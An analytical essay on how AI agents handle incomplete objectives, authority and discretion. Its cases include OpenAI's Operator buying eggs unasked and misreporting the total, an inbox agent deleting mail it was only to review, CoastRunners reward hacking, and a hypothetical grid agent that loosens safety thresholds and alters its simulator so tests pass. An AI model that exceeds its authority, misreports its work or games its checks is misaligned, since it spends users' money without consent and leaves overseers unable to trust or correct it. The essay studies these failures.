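# Incomplete objectives and discretion in delegated AI agents

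## What is handed over when a task is delegated to an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools or accounts, often over many steps, to carry out a task for a person or organization, called its principal. Principals usually describe a task in a sentence or two. This description leaves out much of what they care about and occasionally misstates what they want, so the agent has to make choices that nobody made in advance. The principal may not have meant to hand over some of these choices.

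The problem of incomplete instructions is much older than AI. Anyone who hires a lawyer, a broker or a builder depends on that person to act well on such instructions, and economists and common-law judges have long worked on the problem. Kolt (2025) applies both traditions to AI in *Governing AI Agents*. Computer scientists mostly treat it as a problem of value alignment, which means making an AI system act according to human values and intentions, including unwritten ones. Riedl and Desai (2025) argue in *AI Agents and the Law* that the legal and technical approaches meet much the same need, because neither a client nor a programmer can list every acceptable way of doing a task.

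### The egg purchase

In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), performs tasks on the web by typing, clicking and scrolling in its own browser. Newspaper columnist Geoffrey Fowler tried it for a week and described the results in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025). In one test, he asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and gave his address. Operator needed his logins for grocery delivery services to search, so he supplied them. Those services also held his credit card details, which he did not think of at the time.

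Operator first found a $5.99 carton on a site called Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it switched to Instacart, another delivery service. Fowler walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later his credit card app alerted him to a purchase. Operator had bought a dozen large white eggs for $13.19. With $7.99 for delivery, $4 in service fees, a $3 priority fee, a $3 tip and 25 cents for a bag, the total was $31.43. Operator reported the purchase afterwards but gave the total as $19.68, probably because Instacart's checkout screen obscured some of the fees. It had declined an offer of an Instacart membership. The AI Incident Database's *Operator* page dates the purchase to February 7, 2025. OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards.

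Fowler's request specified the product, the quantity, that it could be delivered to his address, and that cheaper was better. It did not specify whether "cheapest" meant the listed price or the total he would pay. The Mercato carton had a much lower listed price, but the comparison of totals is less clear. Four Mercato cartons, the fewest that would meet the minimum order, came to $23.96 before fees. That was less than he paid for one carton from Instacart, but he would have received 48 eggs when he had asked for twelve. He also set no price limit and didn't mention tips or delivery speed, though a priority fee is hard to reconcile with any reading of "cheapest".

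He had let Operator log in, search, and fill a cart at Mercato to see a total. His view that he had asked only for a search seems right. The verb he chose was "find". He did want eggs he could have delivered, and he gave an address and opened accounts that had cards attached, which could suggest that he had permitted more. But a search for delivery prices also needs an address and a login, so neither is much evidence that he wanted to buy.

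### How an agent works

Computer scientists have no single agreed definition of an agent. Riedl and Desai adopt one in which an agent is an artificial entity that acts in accordance with an objective to change the state of its environment. Acting to change its environment separates an agent from a chatbot. A language model on its own takes in and produces text, and a person then decides what, if anything, to do about it. Kolt likens the language model to a copilot and the agent, which can pursue an open-ended goal, draw up a plan and carry it out with little human involvement, to an autopilot.

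In most current agents, a language model runs inside a loop. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, which describes the company's programming agent, treats this loop as the core logic connecting the user, the model and the tools. In outline, ordinary software gives the model the user's request and a list of tools, which are operations the software can perform. The model writes a tool call, which names a tool and gives the values to use with it. The software performs the operation and adds the result to the model's input. The model reads the result and writes another call, and this continues until it instead writes the user a question or a final report.

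Operator used a computer as a person does, with a mouse and keyboard. In *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) discussed a copy of the agent's instructions that Johann Rehberger had extracted. The instructions included tools to move the pointer, scroll, click, drag, press keys and type. A click call contains little more than a screen position and a choice of mouse button. The model picks a point from a screenshot and gets another screenshot after the click.

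An agent buying eggs uses the same kind of call, a click, to open a product page and to place the order. The loop itself doesn't mark the order as more consequential. Only the model's training, its instructions, or a check that runs outside the model can stop the agent at the checkout. This matters even more for programming agents. According to Willison, these usually have a dozen or more tools, and the most powerful ones let the model run code it has written, so one tool can do a very wide range of things.

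Fowler's experiment took less than ten minutes. As of late 2026, developers sell agents for work that has no set end. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), for example, describes "always-on agents" that each have their own computer and take on ongoing responsibilities across whatever apps the user connects. Researchers now test agents on tasks ranging from shopping and travel to office work, software, finance, healthcare and law.

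### Where the objective comes from

An agent's objective is whatever specifies what it should achieve. A commercial agent's objective comes from its training, its standing instructions and the user's request, so Fowler's sentence was only the last part of Operator's objective.

An agent is trained before a user delegates any task to it. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a safety report, explains that the model first learned from examples how to read a screen and click accurately. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a high score, then taught it to reason, correct its errors and cope with unexpected events. OpenAI also sorted the actions a user might want by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse them. It wanted the model to ask the user to confirm before making purchases, sending emails or deleting calendar events. It ruled out stock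 trading altogether.

*Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI developers around the world increasingly publish what they are aiming for in training. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes its own role in training as crucial. Training shifts how a model tends to behave, but it does not make the model follow such a document the way a computer executes code. *Claude's Constitution* acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the text.

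The company that deploys an agent also gives it standing instructions in a system prompt, a text that the model receives at the start of every conversation and that the user normally does not see. Willison points out that system prompts for programming agents can run to hundreds of lines. The January 2025 version of Operator's system prompt, which he quotes, required the model to get the user's confirmation before the last step of any task with outside effects, and the first example listed was "submitting purchases". It also instructed the model not to ask before adding items to a cart.

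The user's request is usually the last and shortest part of what an agent receives. It may come with other evidence of what the user wants. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the October 2026 revision of the Model Spec adds guidance on how a model should use earlier conversations and memories to work out a person's intentions.

Each layer has its own principal. Askell and colleagues use the word "principal" for Anthropic, for the "operators" who build products on its models, and for the end users. OpenAI's arrangement is similar. The company sets the boundaries and trains the model, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work subject to both. When instructions conflict, the model is supposed to follow the higher-ranked party. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* distinguishes hard rules,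 which neither developers nor users can override, from a larger set of defaults that can be changed on request. For example, a user can generally get the model to roast them despite a default against abuse, but cannot get help with a bomb. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October revision with its predecessor and found the ranking of OpenAI, developers and users essentially unchanged.

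Counting the developer as a principal is useful, though a little odd, as long as it is clear which principal is meant. In the ordinary sense, Operator was acting for Fowler, since it spent his money on a delivery to his home. OpenAI was more like a staffing agency that trains its people and sends them out under house rules. But the developer's rules bind the agent, and some of them protect people other than the user, so the wider use of the word is worth keeping.

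Fowler's request did not say whether Operator could buy the eggs, but OpenAI had addressed that question in training and, assuming the prompt had not changed by the following month, in the system prompt. Operator was supposed to ask rather than guess, but it bought the eggs without asking. Fowler could not establish why, and OpenAI told him only that it was examining why Operator occasionally failed to send confirmations.

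### Gaps, errors, discretion and authority

A gap is something the principal cares about that the objective leaves out or states unclearly. Fowler cared how much he spent, but his request included no spending limit. Everyday requests are full of such gaps because nobody can foresee everything that might come up.

An error is a point on which the objective specifies something other than what the principal wants. Suppose Fowler had wanted to spend as little as possible but had typed "order from the shop with the lowest listed price". An agent that followed this instruction to the letter would have gone to Mercato and met the $20 minimum. An error like this is harder for an agent to notice than an omission, because a wrong instruction can look complete. The agent's own mistakes are a separate matter. When Fowler had Operator look for a cheaper internet plan, it missed a minus sign and reported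 a plan at $13 a month, when the page showed one costing $13 less than his current plan. Rewording the request would not obviously have prevented that mistake.

Discretion is the room an agent has to choose when its objective and other binding standards do not settle what to do. Operator had some discretion because Fowler had not told it which shops to try or in what order. When it left Mercato for Instacart, it was using freedom that any shopper on an errand would expect to have.

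Authority concerns what the agent may do at all. An agent has actual authority to do whatever it reasonably understands its principal to have permitted, whether explicitly or by implication. Leaving the price unspecified is therefore different from giving permission to spend. Riedl and Desai mention Fowler's eggs when discussing how an agent sent to buy groceries should weigh high prices during a bird flu outbreak against going without a staple food. That is a difficult question for an agent with authority to buy, but Operator had no authority to buy the eggs at any price.

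*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a woman named Emily who asks an agent to go through her work inbox and suggest messages she could archive or delete. The agent returns its suggestions, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a few emails. She checks and finds that the deleted emails were only promotions. Although she has lost nothing of value, the agent made decisions that she had only asked it to advise on.

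### Being able to and being allowed to

Instacart accepted the order because Fowler's account was open and his card was valid. Operator therefore had permission in the sense used in computer security, where administrators assign each account a role and the software enforces exact limits on what that role can do. This technical permission depends on credentials and settings, whereas authority depends on what the principal allowed. Zhang and colleagues stress that AI agents receive authority largely through natural language, which is ambiguous and depends on context. They point out that being able to delete the files in a workspace does not give an agent permission to delete them.

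An agent can have technical permission without authority, or the reverse. With the eggs, Operator was able to pay but had no authority to do so, because Fowler had opened his accounts to let it look at prices, and the same login allowed it to pay. With his internet bill, Operator had authority but lacked access. Fowler had told it to go into his Comcast account and look for a cheaper plan, but it stopped after 30 seconds because it had no password.

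An obvious but partial remedy is to narrow the technical permission until it matches the authority. Fowler could have deleted his saved cards first. Developers also do some of this narrowing themselves. According to OpenAI's system card, Operator paused automatically on certain sites, including email services, if the user became inactive or left the page. But the same account often both shows a customer the delivered price and places the order, and restricting a click tool to harmless clicks requires something that understands what each button does. Interruptions also have drawbacks, and Fowler counted the constant pausing for information among Operator's biggest limitations.

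The confirmation rule was meant to cover what remained. According to Operator's system card, though, the rule depended on the model to request confirmation before it finalized an action. If the model didn't ask, the click could still go through.

Users of dots, OpenAI's newer agents, choose which apps to connect and separately define what the agents can do on their own. OpenAI also lists a separate check that runs before a dot acts. Someone who connects a mailbox still has to decide whether the agent may send mail from it, to whom, and about what, for situations that have not yet come up.

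## Gaps and errors in an objective

An objective has a gap when the principal prefers one of two possible actions but the objective favors neither. It has an error when it favors the action the principal likes less. Fowler's request had a gap if he would rather have gone without eggs than pay $31.43, because nothing in it compared buying an expensive carton with buying none. An error could arise if one shop lists eggs at $4 and charges $15 for delivery, while another lists them at $6 and charges $5 for delivery. If a shopper wants to pay as little as possible but writes "use the shop with the lowest listed price", the agent would spend $19 instead of $11.

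This test applies to each choice separately, so a single sentence can have a gap on one matter and an error on another and still be adequate for everything else. The result doesn't depend on what the agent could have known, so gaps include those any shopper would fill correctly without noticing as well as those nobody could fill without asking.

When an objective has a gap, an agent can follow the instruction to the letter and still do what the principal wants, provided it chooses well. But following an instruction to the letter gives the wrong result if the objective contains an error. The agent can then do right only if it is allowed to depart from the wording to serve the purpose, however well it understands the principal.

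Ambiguity is a feature of words. "Cheapest", for example, can mean the lowest price or the lowest total. The ambiguity creates a gap only when the two readings lead to different purchases and nothing else in the situation shows which one the speaker meant. If one shop has both the lowest price and the lowest total, the ambiguity makes no difference. Many gaps involve no ambiguity. "A dozen eggs" has one meaning, but it covers large and small eggs, and eggs from caged hens.

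Instructions can conflict even when each fully and accurately states what its author wants. OpenAI did not want Operator to trade stocks, but a user who tells it to sell some shares wants them sold, and the agent cannot obey both. A ranking of principals settles most conflicts like this. If both instructions come from the same person and no ranking applies, the instructions together do not determine what the agent should do, which leaves a gap in the objective.

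### A game for the children

The difficult phrase in these definitions is "what the principal wants". Wittgenstein tests it with an example in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Someone tells him to show the children a game, he teaches them to gamble with dice, and the other person objects that he didn't mean that sort of game. Wittgenstein asks whether the speaker must have had the exclusion of dice in mind when he gave the order. According to Day's *A Page Concordance for Unnumbered Remarks in Philosophical Investigations*, the remark is one of several that Wittgenstein wrote on slips and inserted in his typescript. It belongs with §70, which concerns whether people who cannot define "game" know what they mean by it.

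If people can mean to exclude only what they have thought about, most gaps disappear. A parent who had never thought about dice would have had no wish about them, so the order could not have omitted one, and "I didn't mean that" would be a new instruction. But a parent who walks in on the dice game does not seem to be making a new decision. Wittgenstein's remarks on a builder's order, "Bring me a slab", also suggest that people can mean to exclude things without thinking of them. That order contrasts with others, such as "Bring two slabs", because the builder's language contains them, even if he doesn't think of them as he speaks.

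On this view, if people would reject an outcome on sight because of concerns they already have, avoiding that outcome is part of what they want. The order to show the children a game then has a gap. "A game" covers both gambling and hide-and-seek, so the helper could have obeyed and pleased the parent by choosing hide-and-seek. The order would have contained an error if the parent had asked for "the game in the blue box" without knowing that the box held dice and betting chips.

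A problem with answering no is that principals can invent wishes afterwards. Suppose the helper teaches chess, a child loses and cries, and the parent complains that he didn't mean that sort of game either. He may have had this concern all along, or he may just dislike the outcome. The natural test is whether he would have ruled out chess if someone had mentioned it beforehand, but nobody can apply that test with much confidence after the fact.

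Sometimes the person giving an order had no earlier wish that would settle what to do. Wittgenstein also imagines a builder who calls for a tool by name, not knowing that it has broken. The assistant might stand at a loss or show him the pieces, and Wittgenstein comments, "We have not settled anything about this." The builder presumably cares what the assistant does, so the order has a gap, but nothing he had in mind when he gave it would fill that gap. They could agree that the assistant shakes his head whenever a tool is broken, but that rule wouldn't cover lost tools.

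A loose order can still be a good one. Shawver's *Aphorism 70-75 from Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* reprints, with commentary, a passage in which Wittgenstein defends "Stand roughly there" as an order people can use. He also defends explaining what a game is by giving examples, since people can misunderstand any general definition too.

### The boat race

The standard AI example of an error in an objective comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by reinforcement learning. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress round the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing.

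The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its laps to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but its average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players.

The researchers preferred finishing to circling, but circling scored higher, so the objective contained an error. That error came from an omission, because the score included nothing for finishing. DeepMind (2020) treats the points as a shaping reward, which is a reward for intermediate steps that makes a task easier to learn. Such rewards can change which behavior scores best. Designers can avoid this, roughly, by rewarding only net progress, so that a boat that returns to where it started gains no points overall.

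Even a small reward for an intermediate step can cause this problem. In the central example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the final goal gives a large reward, M, but reaching it commits the agent to spending a very long time in another state. An agent that stays at the intermediate step receives M/20 on average, which is more than it would average by pursuing the goal. The best-scoring agent therefore never goes to the goal, even though the designer identified it correctly and gave it by far the largest reward.

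Human players see the same CoastRunners score but mostly race, because they already know what a race is and want to finish it. The learning agent had only the score. Whether an objective is adequate therefore depends partly on what its recipient already knows and wants. An agent told in English to win the boat race could at least notice that circling a lagoon isn't racing, but the CoastRunners agent was given no statement of the purpose apart from the score.

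### Why nobody writes a complete objective

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares reward functions with contracts. In economics, the ideal is a complete contingent contract, which is enforceable and specifies what the agent receives for every action in every state of the world. Real contracts fall far short of this ideal. Even a seemingly complete contract, such as "deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and I'll pay you $200," omits conditions. The parties probably don't intend delivery if a hurricane destroys the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten.

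One reason for gaps in an objective is that people don't think of everything. A reward designer may not foresee, for example, that a robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock over a vase in its path. Another reason is that thinking and drafting take effort, so people leave out even cases they could have foreseen. Fowler could have written a page of instructions about eggs, but buying them himself would have been quicker. Reward designers also leave out cases to save engineering effort.

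People also leave things out of an objective because they cannot include them usefully. Parties to a contract omit terms when they cannot describe the condition clearly, or when a court could not verify it at a reasonable cost. Designers omit terms from a reward function when including them would pose a learning problem that no known technique solves. In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's example, designers can reward a car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but would struggle to reward it for accommodating other drivers. Economists' theory of what happens to unmeasured work when an employer pays for the measured part also applies here.

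Parties may also leave a contract term open on purpose, either because they expect to know more later and renegotiate or because they prefer to let a court fill the gap if a dispute arises. An AI developer faces a similar choice between delaying a release to learn more about what to reward and releasing now with a plan to revise. Leaving a gap can be the best available option, although it exposes people to the consequences until the gap is filled.

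The last reason is strategic. A seller who knows about an unlikely problem may keep quiet because raising it would weaken the seller's bargaining position. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede that this reason applies less neatly to AI, since designers do not bargain with machines over reward functions, but they offer two looser parallels. Designers sometimes hide information from a system during training to make it perform better in new settings. A powerful future system that expected people to rewrite its reward function might also withhold information to preserve the existing one.

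They conclude from this that reward misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Later papers extend the argument to language models. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) argues that anticipating every scenario in an agent's instructions would be impossibly costly. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) adds that the human judgments used in training cover a finite set of situations, while the models can encounter an unlimited number.

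The conclusion is hard to dispute as a claim about gaps, and its exceptions are narrow. A chess program that earns a point for a win and half a point for a draw has a complete objective for practical purposes, because the board and the rules limit what it can affect. If the program could run commands on the computer hosting the game, the same objective would reward it for winning by tampering with the opponent's software.

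Lack of time or imagination explains why a person leaves things out of an objective, but it doesn't obviously explain why they write down the wrong thing. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield move from one to the other with little comment, listing reasons why contracts are "incomplete" beside reasons why rewards are "misspecified". The step is legitimate for reward functions because a reward function assigns a number to everything the agent might do, so an omission can become an error. A contract can leave late delivery unaddressed, but a score that counts only price gives lateness a weight of zero. When two offers cost the same, the score leaves the choice open. If one is a cent cheaper but arrives three weeks later, it wrongly gets the better score.

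Their argument does not show that misspecification usually matters, since even an unavoidable error may do little harm. It relies on an analogy and some well-chosen cases, and does not measure how often imperfect objectives lead to bad behavior. OpenAI observed in its account of the boat race that imperfect proxies often work well.

### What an omission costs

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when an incomplete objective is harmful. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world, and more of each is always better. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The person can describe only some of the attributes to the agent, and gives it a proxy, or stand-in objective, that rises with those and ignores the rest. This proxy is the agent's only connection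 to what the person wants, and the agent improves it step by step until it can go no higher.

Suppose a situation has two attributes, x and y, and its value is √x + √y. Neither attribute can fall below zero, and their sum cannot exceed 100. The principal tells the agent only to raise x. The agent starts at x = 36 and y = 36, which uses 72 of the 100 units.

| Stage | x | y | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
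| Start | 36 | 36 | 12 |
| Spare resources used up | 64 | 36 | 14 |
| Back to the starting value | about 95 | about 5 | 12 |
| x as high as possible | 100 | 0 | 10 |

The agent first puts the 28 spare units into x, which brings the split to 64 and 36, and the principal gains. After that, the agent can raise x only by taking from y. Each further step makes the principal worse off, because it moves the split further from the best possible one, 50 and 50, which is worth about 14.14. The decline is slow at first. A principal who checked only whether they were better off than at the start would see nothing wrong until y had fallen to about 5.

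Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem covers this example. If the agent's work settles at some final state, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. Otherwise, the agent could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. This would increase its score, so its work would not have settled.

The second theorem is more alarming. It does not apply to the square-root example, where y can fall no lower than 0 and value no lower than 10. Some attributes can get far worse than that, as a company's net worth can when its debts grow. The theorem needs two conditions. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either infeasible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. Then, for any given level of value, pursuing a fixed incomplete proxy eventually takes the principal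 below it. This holds whichever attributes the proxy contains and whatever method the agent uses to raise it.

The paper illustrates the pattern with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they include only the first two in the proxy because the others are harder to measure. Overall value rises, levels off and then falls. The same thing happens whichever two of the four the proxy includes.

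The referees for *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), whose reports were published by the machine learning conference NeurIPS, questioned how much of the result follows from the model's set-up. One thought the proofs correct but said that the assumption of steady increase in every attribute was "doing a lot of work", and paraphrased the theorems as fairly simple intuitions. The criticism is fair, because the model makes everything the principal values compete for the same resources, which is often false in ordinary life. An agent told to reduce a household's electricity use will probably reduce its bill as well, so omitting the bill from the instruction does no harm.

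The agent in the model also never stops while a higher score is possible. An agent told to buy the cheapest dozen eggs is closer to this than one told only to buy a dozen, which can finish the job. There may always be another site to search and another cent to save by giving up time, quality or the shopper's privacy.

Another referee objected that the model assumed an agent able to do arbitrary tasks, whereas real systems had specific jobs and engineers tested the objective for each one. This objection was reasonable in 2020, but it is much weaker now that companies sell agents that follow untested instructions to do almost anything a person can do with a browser or a command line.

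Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies and a combination of them. The first is to make the agent leave the omitted attributes as they are. In the example, y stays at 36, x stops at 64, and the principal keeps a value of 14. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain for the principal. But the agent has to protect a large set of things that nobody has listed for it. One referee pointed out that keeping things constant can also be undesirable in a world that changes by itself. If the proxy omits the height of a growing tree, the agent would have to keep cutting the tree to stop its height from changing.

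The second remedy is for the person to check in at regular intervals and either change the proxy or switch the agent off. When x is 64 and y is 36, a little more y is worth about 0.083 per unit, compared with 0.063 for x. The person should therefore change the instruction to "raise y" and stop the agent when x and y are equal. More generally, the proxy should contain whichever attributes matter most at the margin, and the person should revise it as these change. This works only if the agent doesn't waste resources and moves slowly enough for the person to keep up. An agent that destroyed a lot of y for a tiny gain in x would do harm before anyone could react, so the only safe course would be to switch it off at once. Regular check-ins also wouldn't help if the agent raised x from 64 to 100 between two of them.

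When both remedies are used together, the person includes in the proxy only the attributes where a small change matters most and those where it matters least, and the agent holds everything else fixed. Repeating this leads to the best feasible state.

A referee complained that these remedies require the person to know which attributes matter most, and that a person who knew this could state the true objective. A partial answer is that people can often judge a particular trade without being able to write down the rule behind their judgment. Fowler never thought to exclude a priority fee, but he would have recognized that he didn't want one if he had seen it on a confirmation screen. But people still have to notice the attribute that is falling, and they are likely to forget to check the attributes they forgot to mention.

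### How much a safe objective would have to contain

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, March 2026) presents a stronger result about consequentialist objectives, which score only outcomes and ignore how the agent brings them about. In its model, the designer has true preferences over outcomes and gives the agent a proxy for them, fixed in advance. The agent learns how its environment works and picks the course of action that maximizes the proxy.

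They define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. The first is a useless but harmless agent that acts with no information about the world or the designer's wishes, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. The second is a highly capable agent that pursues an objective unrelated to what anyone wants and rearranges the world to achieve it. They assume that the second agent does much worse than the first, and they count any performance below a threshold between the two as catastrophic.

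Their main theorem gives the least information about the designer's preferences that the proxy must carry if the agent is to stay above the threshold. In symbols,

I ≥ D / p.

Here I is the information in bits. D roughly reflects how many bits it takes to pick out a safe outcome, so it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The term p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face and taken for the most attainable outcome. The formula divides by p because the designer writes the proxy before knowing which outcomes will be possible, so the proxy needs a long list of safe outcomes in case the first ones turn out to be unattainable.

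Suppose performance is measured on a scale where 1 is the best possible, the threshold is 0.5, and the unrelated objective yields about 0.01 after the theorem's allowance for variation. D is then about 2.3 bits. If even the most attainable outcome is possible only one time in a billion, the proxy needs about 2.3 billion bits, or a little under 300 megabytes. No one could write that by hand, but it is small compared with the data used to train a language model. The requirement becomes prohibitive when safe outcomes are enormously rarer than this. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. These figures are meant to illustrate scale, and the conclusion depends heavily on them.

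The size of the requirement also depends on how far preferences generalize. The main theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, which is untrue of human preferences. Someone who objects to one blackout will probably object to the next. A second theorem lets the agent generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between them. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement is still huge, but they assume that outcomes in the same group are attainable or unattainable together. That is plausible for small groups but not for a broad one such as "the power stays on and nobody gets hurt", because an agent could nearly always reach some outcome that fits. The value of p for the group would then be close to 1, and most of the requirement would disappear.

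The example of an agent that maintains an energy grid's software is more persuasive than the arithmetic. The agent's reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer who foresaw either move could rule it out, but there are too many such moves to list in advance. The agent also needs considerable skill to make them, since a clumsy one would struggle to get any change accepted.

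A third theorem shows that, however little information the proxy carries, some proxy and some limited degree of optimization will beat the uninformed agent, provided that the courses of action open to that agent are not all equally good. The square-root example similarly shows a gain up to 64 and a loss beyond it. In practice, developers limit optimization by stopping training early or by penalizing a model for straying far from its earlier behavior. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) reports that a method using such a penalty outperformed existing ones in realistic tests. However, a restrained agent may miss valuable things that nobody knew how to do. Marklund and colleagues therefore hope for methods that keep updating the objective while the agent works, which their theorems do not cover.

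### What a language model already supplies

One objection is that today's agents are not much like the boat. The agents in these models start with no information about what people want and learn only what the proxy contains. A language model is trained on a great deal of human writing before anyone gives it a task, and Stanczak and colleagues accept that it absorbs many signals about norms and values during that training. If someone asks it to show the children a game, it is unlikely to suggest gambling.

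Operator's purchase partly supports this. It chose ordinary large eggs and declined the membership, though Fowler's request covered neither. A system that followed only the words of the request could have filled these gaps in much stranger ways. In 2016 OpenAI hoped that training on many similar games might give an agent a "common sense" reward function, which would prioritize finishing a race because that is the usual goal. Language models have acquired something like this common sense on a far larger scale.

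Marklund and colleagues concede that a system trained for a limited time and then deployed with frozen parameters, as is common, is not explicitly maximizing an outcome-based objective while it works. Some people worry that it may behave as if it were, and the paper leaves open when that would be so. Its theorems therefore do not show that a current agent will push any objective to a catastrophic extreme. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems have the same limit, since they also assume an agent that keeps optimizing the proxy until it can rise no further.

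After a language model has learned from text, developers train it further with rewards, and those rewards have errors of their own. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model learns to give answers that the second model scores highly. Stanczak and colleagues note that a model trained this way can learn to give long-winded answers, because length may raise the score even when it doesn't help the user. What a model has learned can also be wrong for the place where it is used. Stanczak and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends an evening at a bar to someone in a region that prohibits alcohol.

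Background knowledge is also much more useful for filling gaps than for correcting errors. An agent can fill a gap with a good guess about what the principal would like, because the instruction leaves it free to act on that guess. When the shopper wrote "use the shop with the lowest listed price", a capable language model could probably work out that the shopper cared about the total price. But acting on that conclusion would mean disobeying a clear instruction, and the shopper might have had a reason the model didn't know about, such as a refund on delivery charges.

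## Discretion: what it is and who holds it

Discretion is the room to choose that an objective and other binding standards leave open. Gaps in an objective often create discretion, but each can exist without the other. If Fowler didn't care which shop his eggs came from, his request had no gap on that point, and Operator was still free to choose the shop. His request did have a gap about payment, but OpenAI's confirmation rule left Operator no discretion to go ahead without confirmation.

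Discretion does not depend on how much an agent can do. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Tamar Frankel, who says that people who hold power on someone else's behalf are able to use it for more purposes than they are allowed to. Making an agent more capable can widen this gap without giving the agent more discretion.

Autonomy, meaning how far an agent works without anyone checking on it, is also separate from discretion. A payroll program may run unattended for years while a fixed formula determines every payment. An assistant who needs approval for each restaurant booking may still be free to choose which restaurants to suggest.

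An agent has discretion when it is allowed to choose between options. One that may book any seat on a plane has discretion even if it always books an aisle seat. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same request can produce different results, but this randomness doesn't give them discretion. An agent that has to sort a list alphabetically has no discretion, even if nobody can predict where it will make mistakes.

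### The sergeant's patrol

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin separated several meanings of "discretion" in *The Model of Rules* (1967). He was attacking the view, which he associated with H. L. A. Hart, that judges have discretion whenever no legal rule settles a case. He thought this view was appealing because the word is ambiguous.

People might say that a sergeant has discretion when a lieutenant orders him to take his five most experienced men on patrol, because experience is hard to compare and he has to use judgment. But he still has to pick the most experienced men, and he can get it wrong. People also use the word for having the final say. If a baseball umpire rules that the runner reached second base before the ball, and no other official can overturn the call, the decision is in the umpire's discretion, even if it is wrong.

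Dworkin called both of these weak senses. In the strong sense, the person is not bound by any standard from the authority in question. If the lieutenant tells the sergeant to pick any five men, the sergeant has strong discretion, because no choice of five would disobey the order.

Dworkin compared discretion to the hole in a doughnut, which exists only because of the ring around it, so it makes sense to ask which standards leave a choice open. A lieutenant's order to pick any five men leaves the choice to the sergeant, but army regulations may still forbid him to send a wounded man. Even if the sergeant has strong discretion, the lieutenant can criticize a choice made out of spite as malicious, though not as disobedient.

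The definition of discretion used here for AI agents is closest to the strong sense. The other two senses remain useful because an agent may have to use judgment to apply a standard that binds it, or may make a decision that nobody can reverse. The boundary between judgment and freedom is not sharp. If six men have equally good claims to be among the five most experienced, the sergeant must use judgment to discover this and is then free to choose which of them to leave behind.

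Dworkin argued that judges have much less "strong discretion" than they seem to, because both rules and principles bind them. One of his examples was *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 case in which a New York court refused to let a man inherit from the grandfather he had murdered. The statute on wills did not exclude murderers, but the court relied on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. So even if a rule doesn't mention a circumstance, the person applying it may not be free to decide as they like. But principles can conflict, and it is disputable whether they then determine one right answer or leave the judge to choose.

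### A million dollars in a few months

Kolt considers a user who gives an AI agent $100,000 and a few months to "make $1 million on a retail web platform". Mustafa Suleyman, now the head of Microsoft AI, proposed this task as a test of what AI can do.

The instruction sets a target, a starting sum and a rough deadline. Kolt points out that it doesn't specify which platform the agent may use, what transactions it may enter, which customers it may target or how it may market to them. He also asks whether the agent has to report what it is doing, when it needs the user's consent, and whether it can delegate work to other agents. It is also unclear whether "make $1 million" refers to sales or profit, and whether the agent may borrow.

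The instruction also doesn't specify how much risk the agent may take. Suppose the agent found only fair gambles, which on average neither gain nor lose money. If it kept going until it had either $1.1 million or nothing, it would make its million one time in eleven and otherwise lose the whole investment. Few users would accept those odds, but the instruction doesn't rule them out.

The agent has strong discretion only over those open points where no binding standard favors one option, such as which of two equally good suppliers to use or whether to list the red mugs before the blue ones. When it decides what to sell, however, it resembles the sergeant looking for his most experienced men. The user wants a profit, so some products are better choices than others, and the agent can choose badly. The same is true of risk if the user's situation shows how much of the $100,000 they can afford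 to lose.

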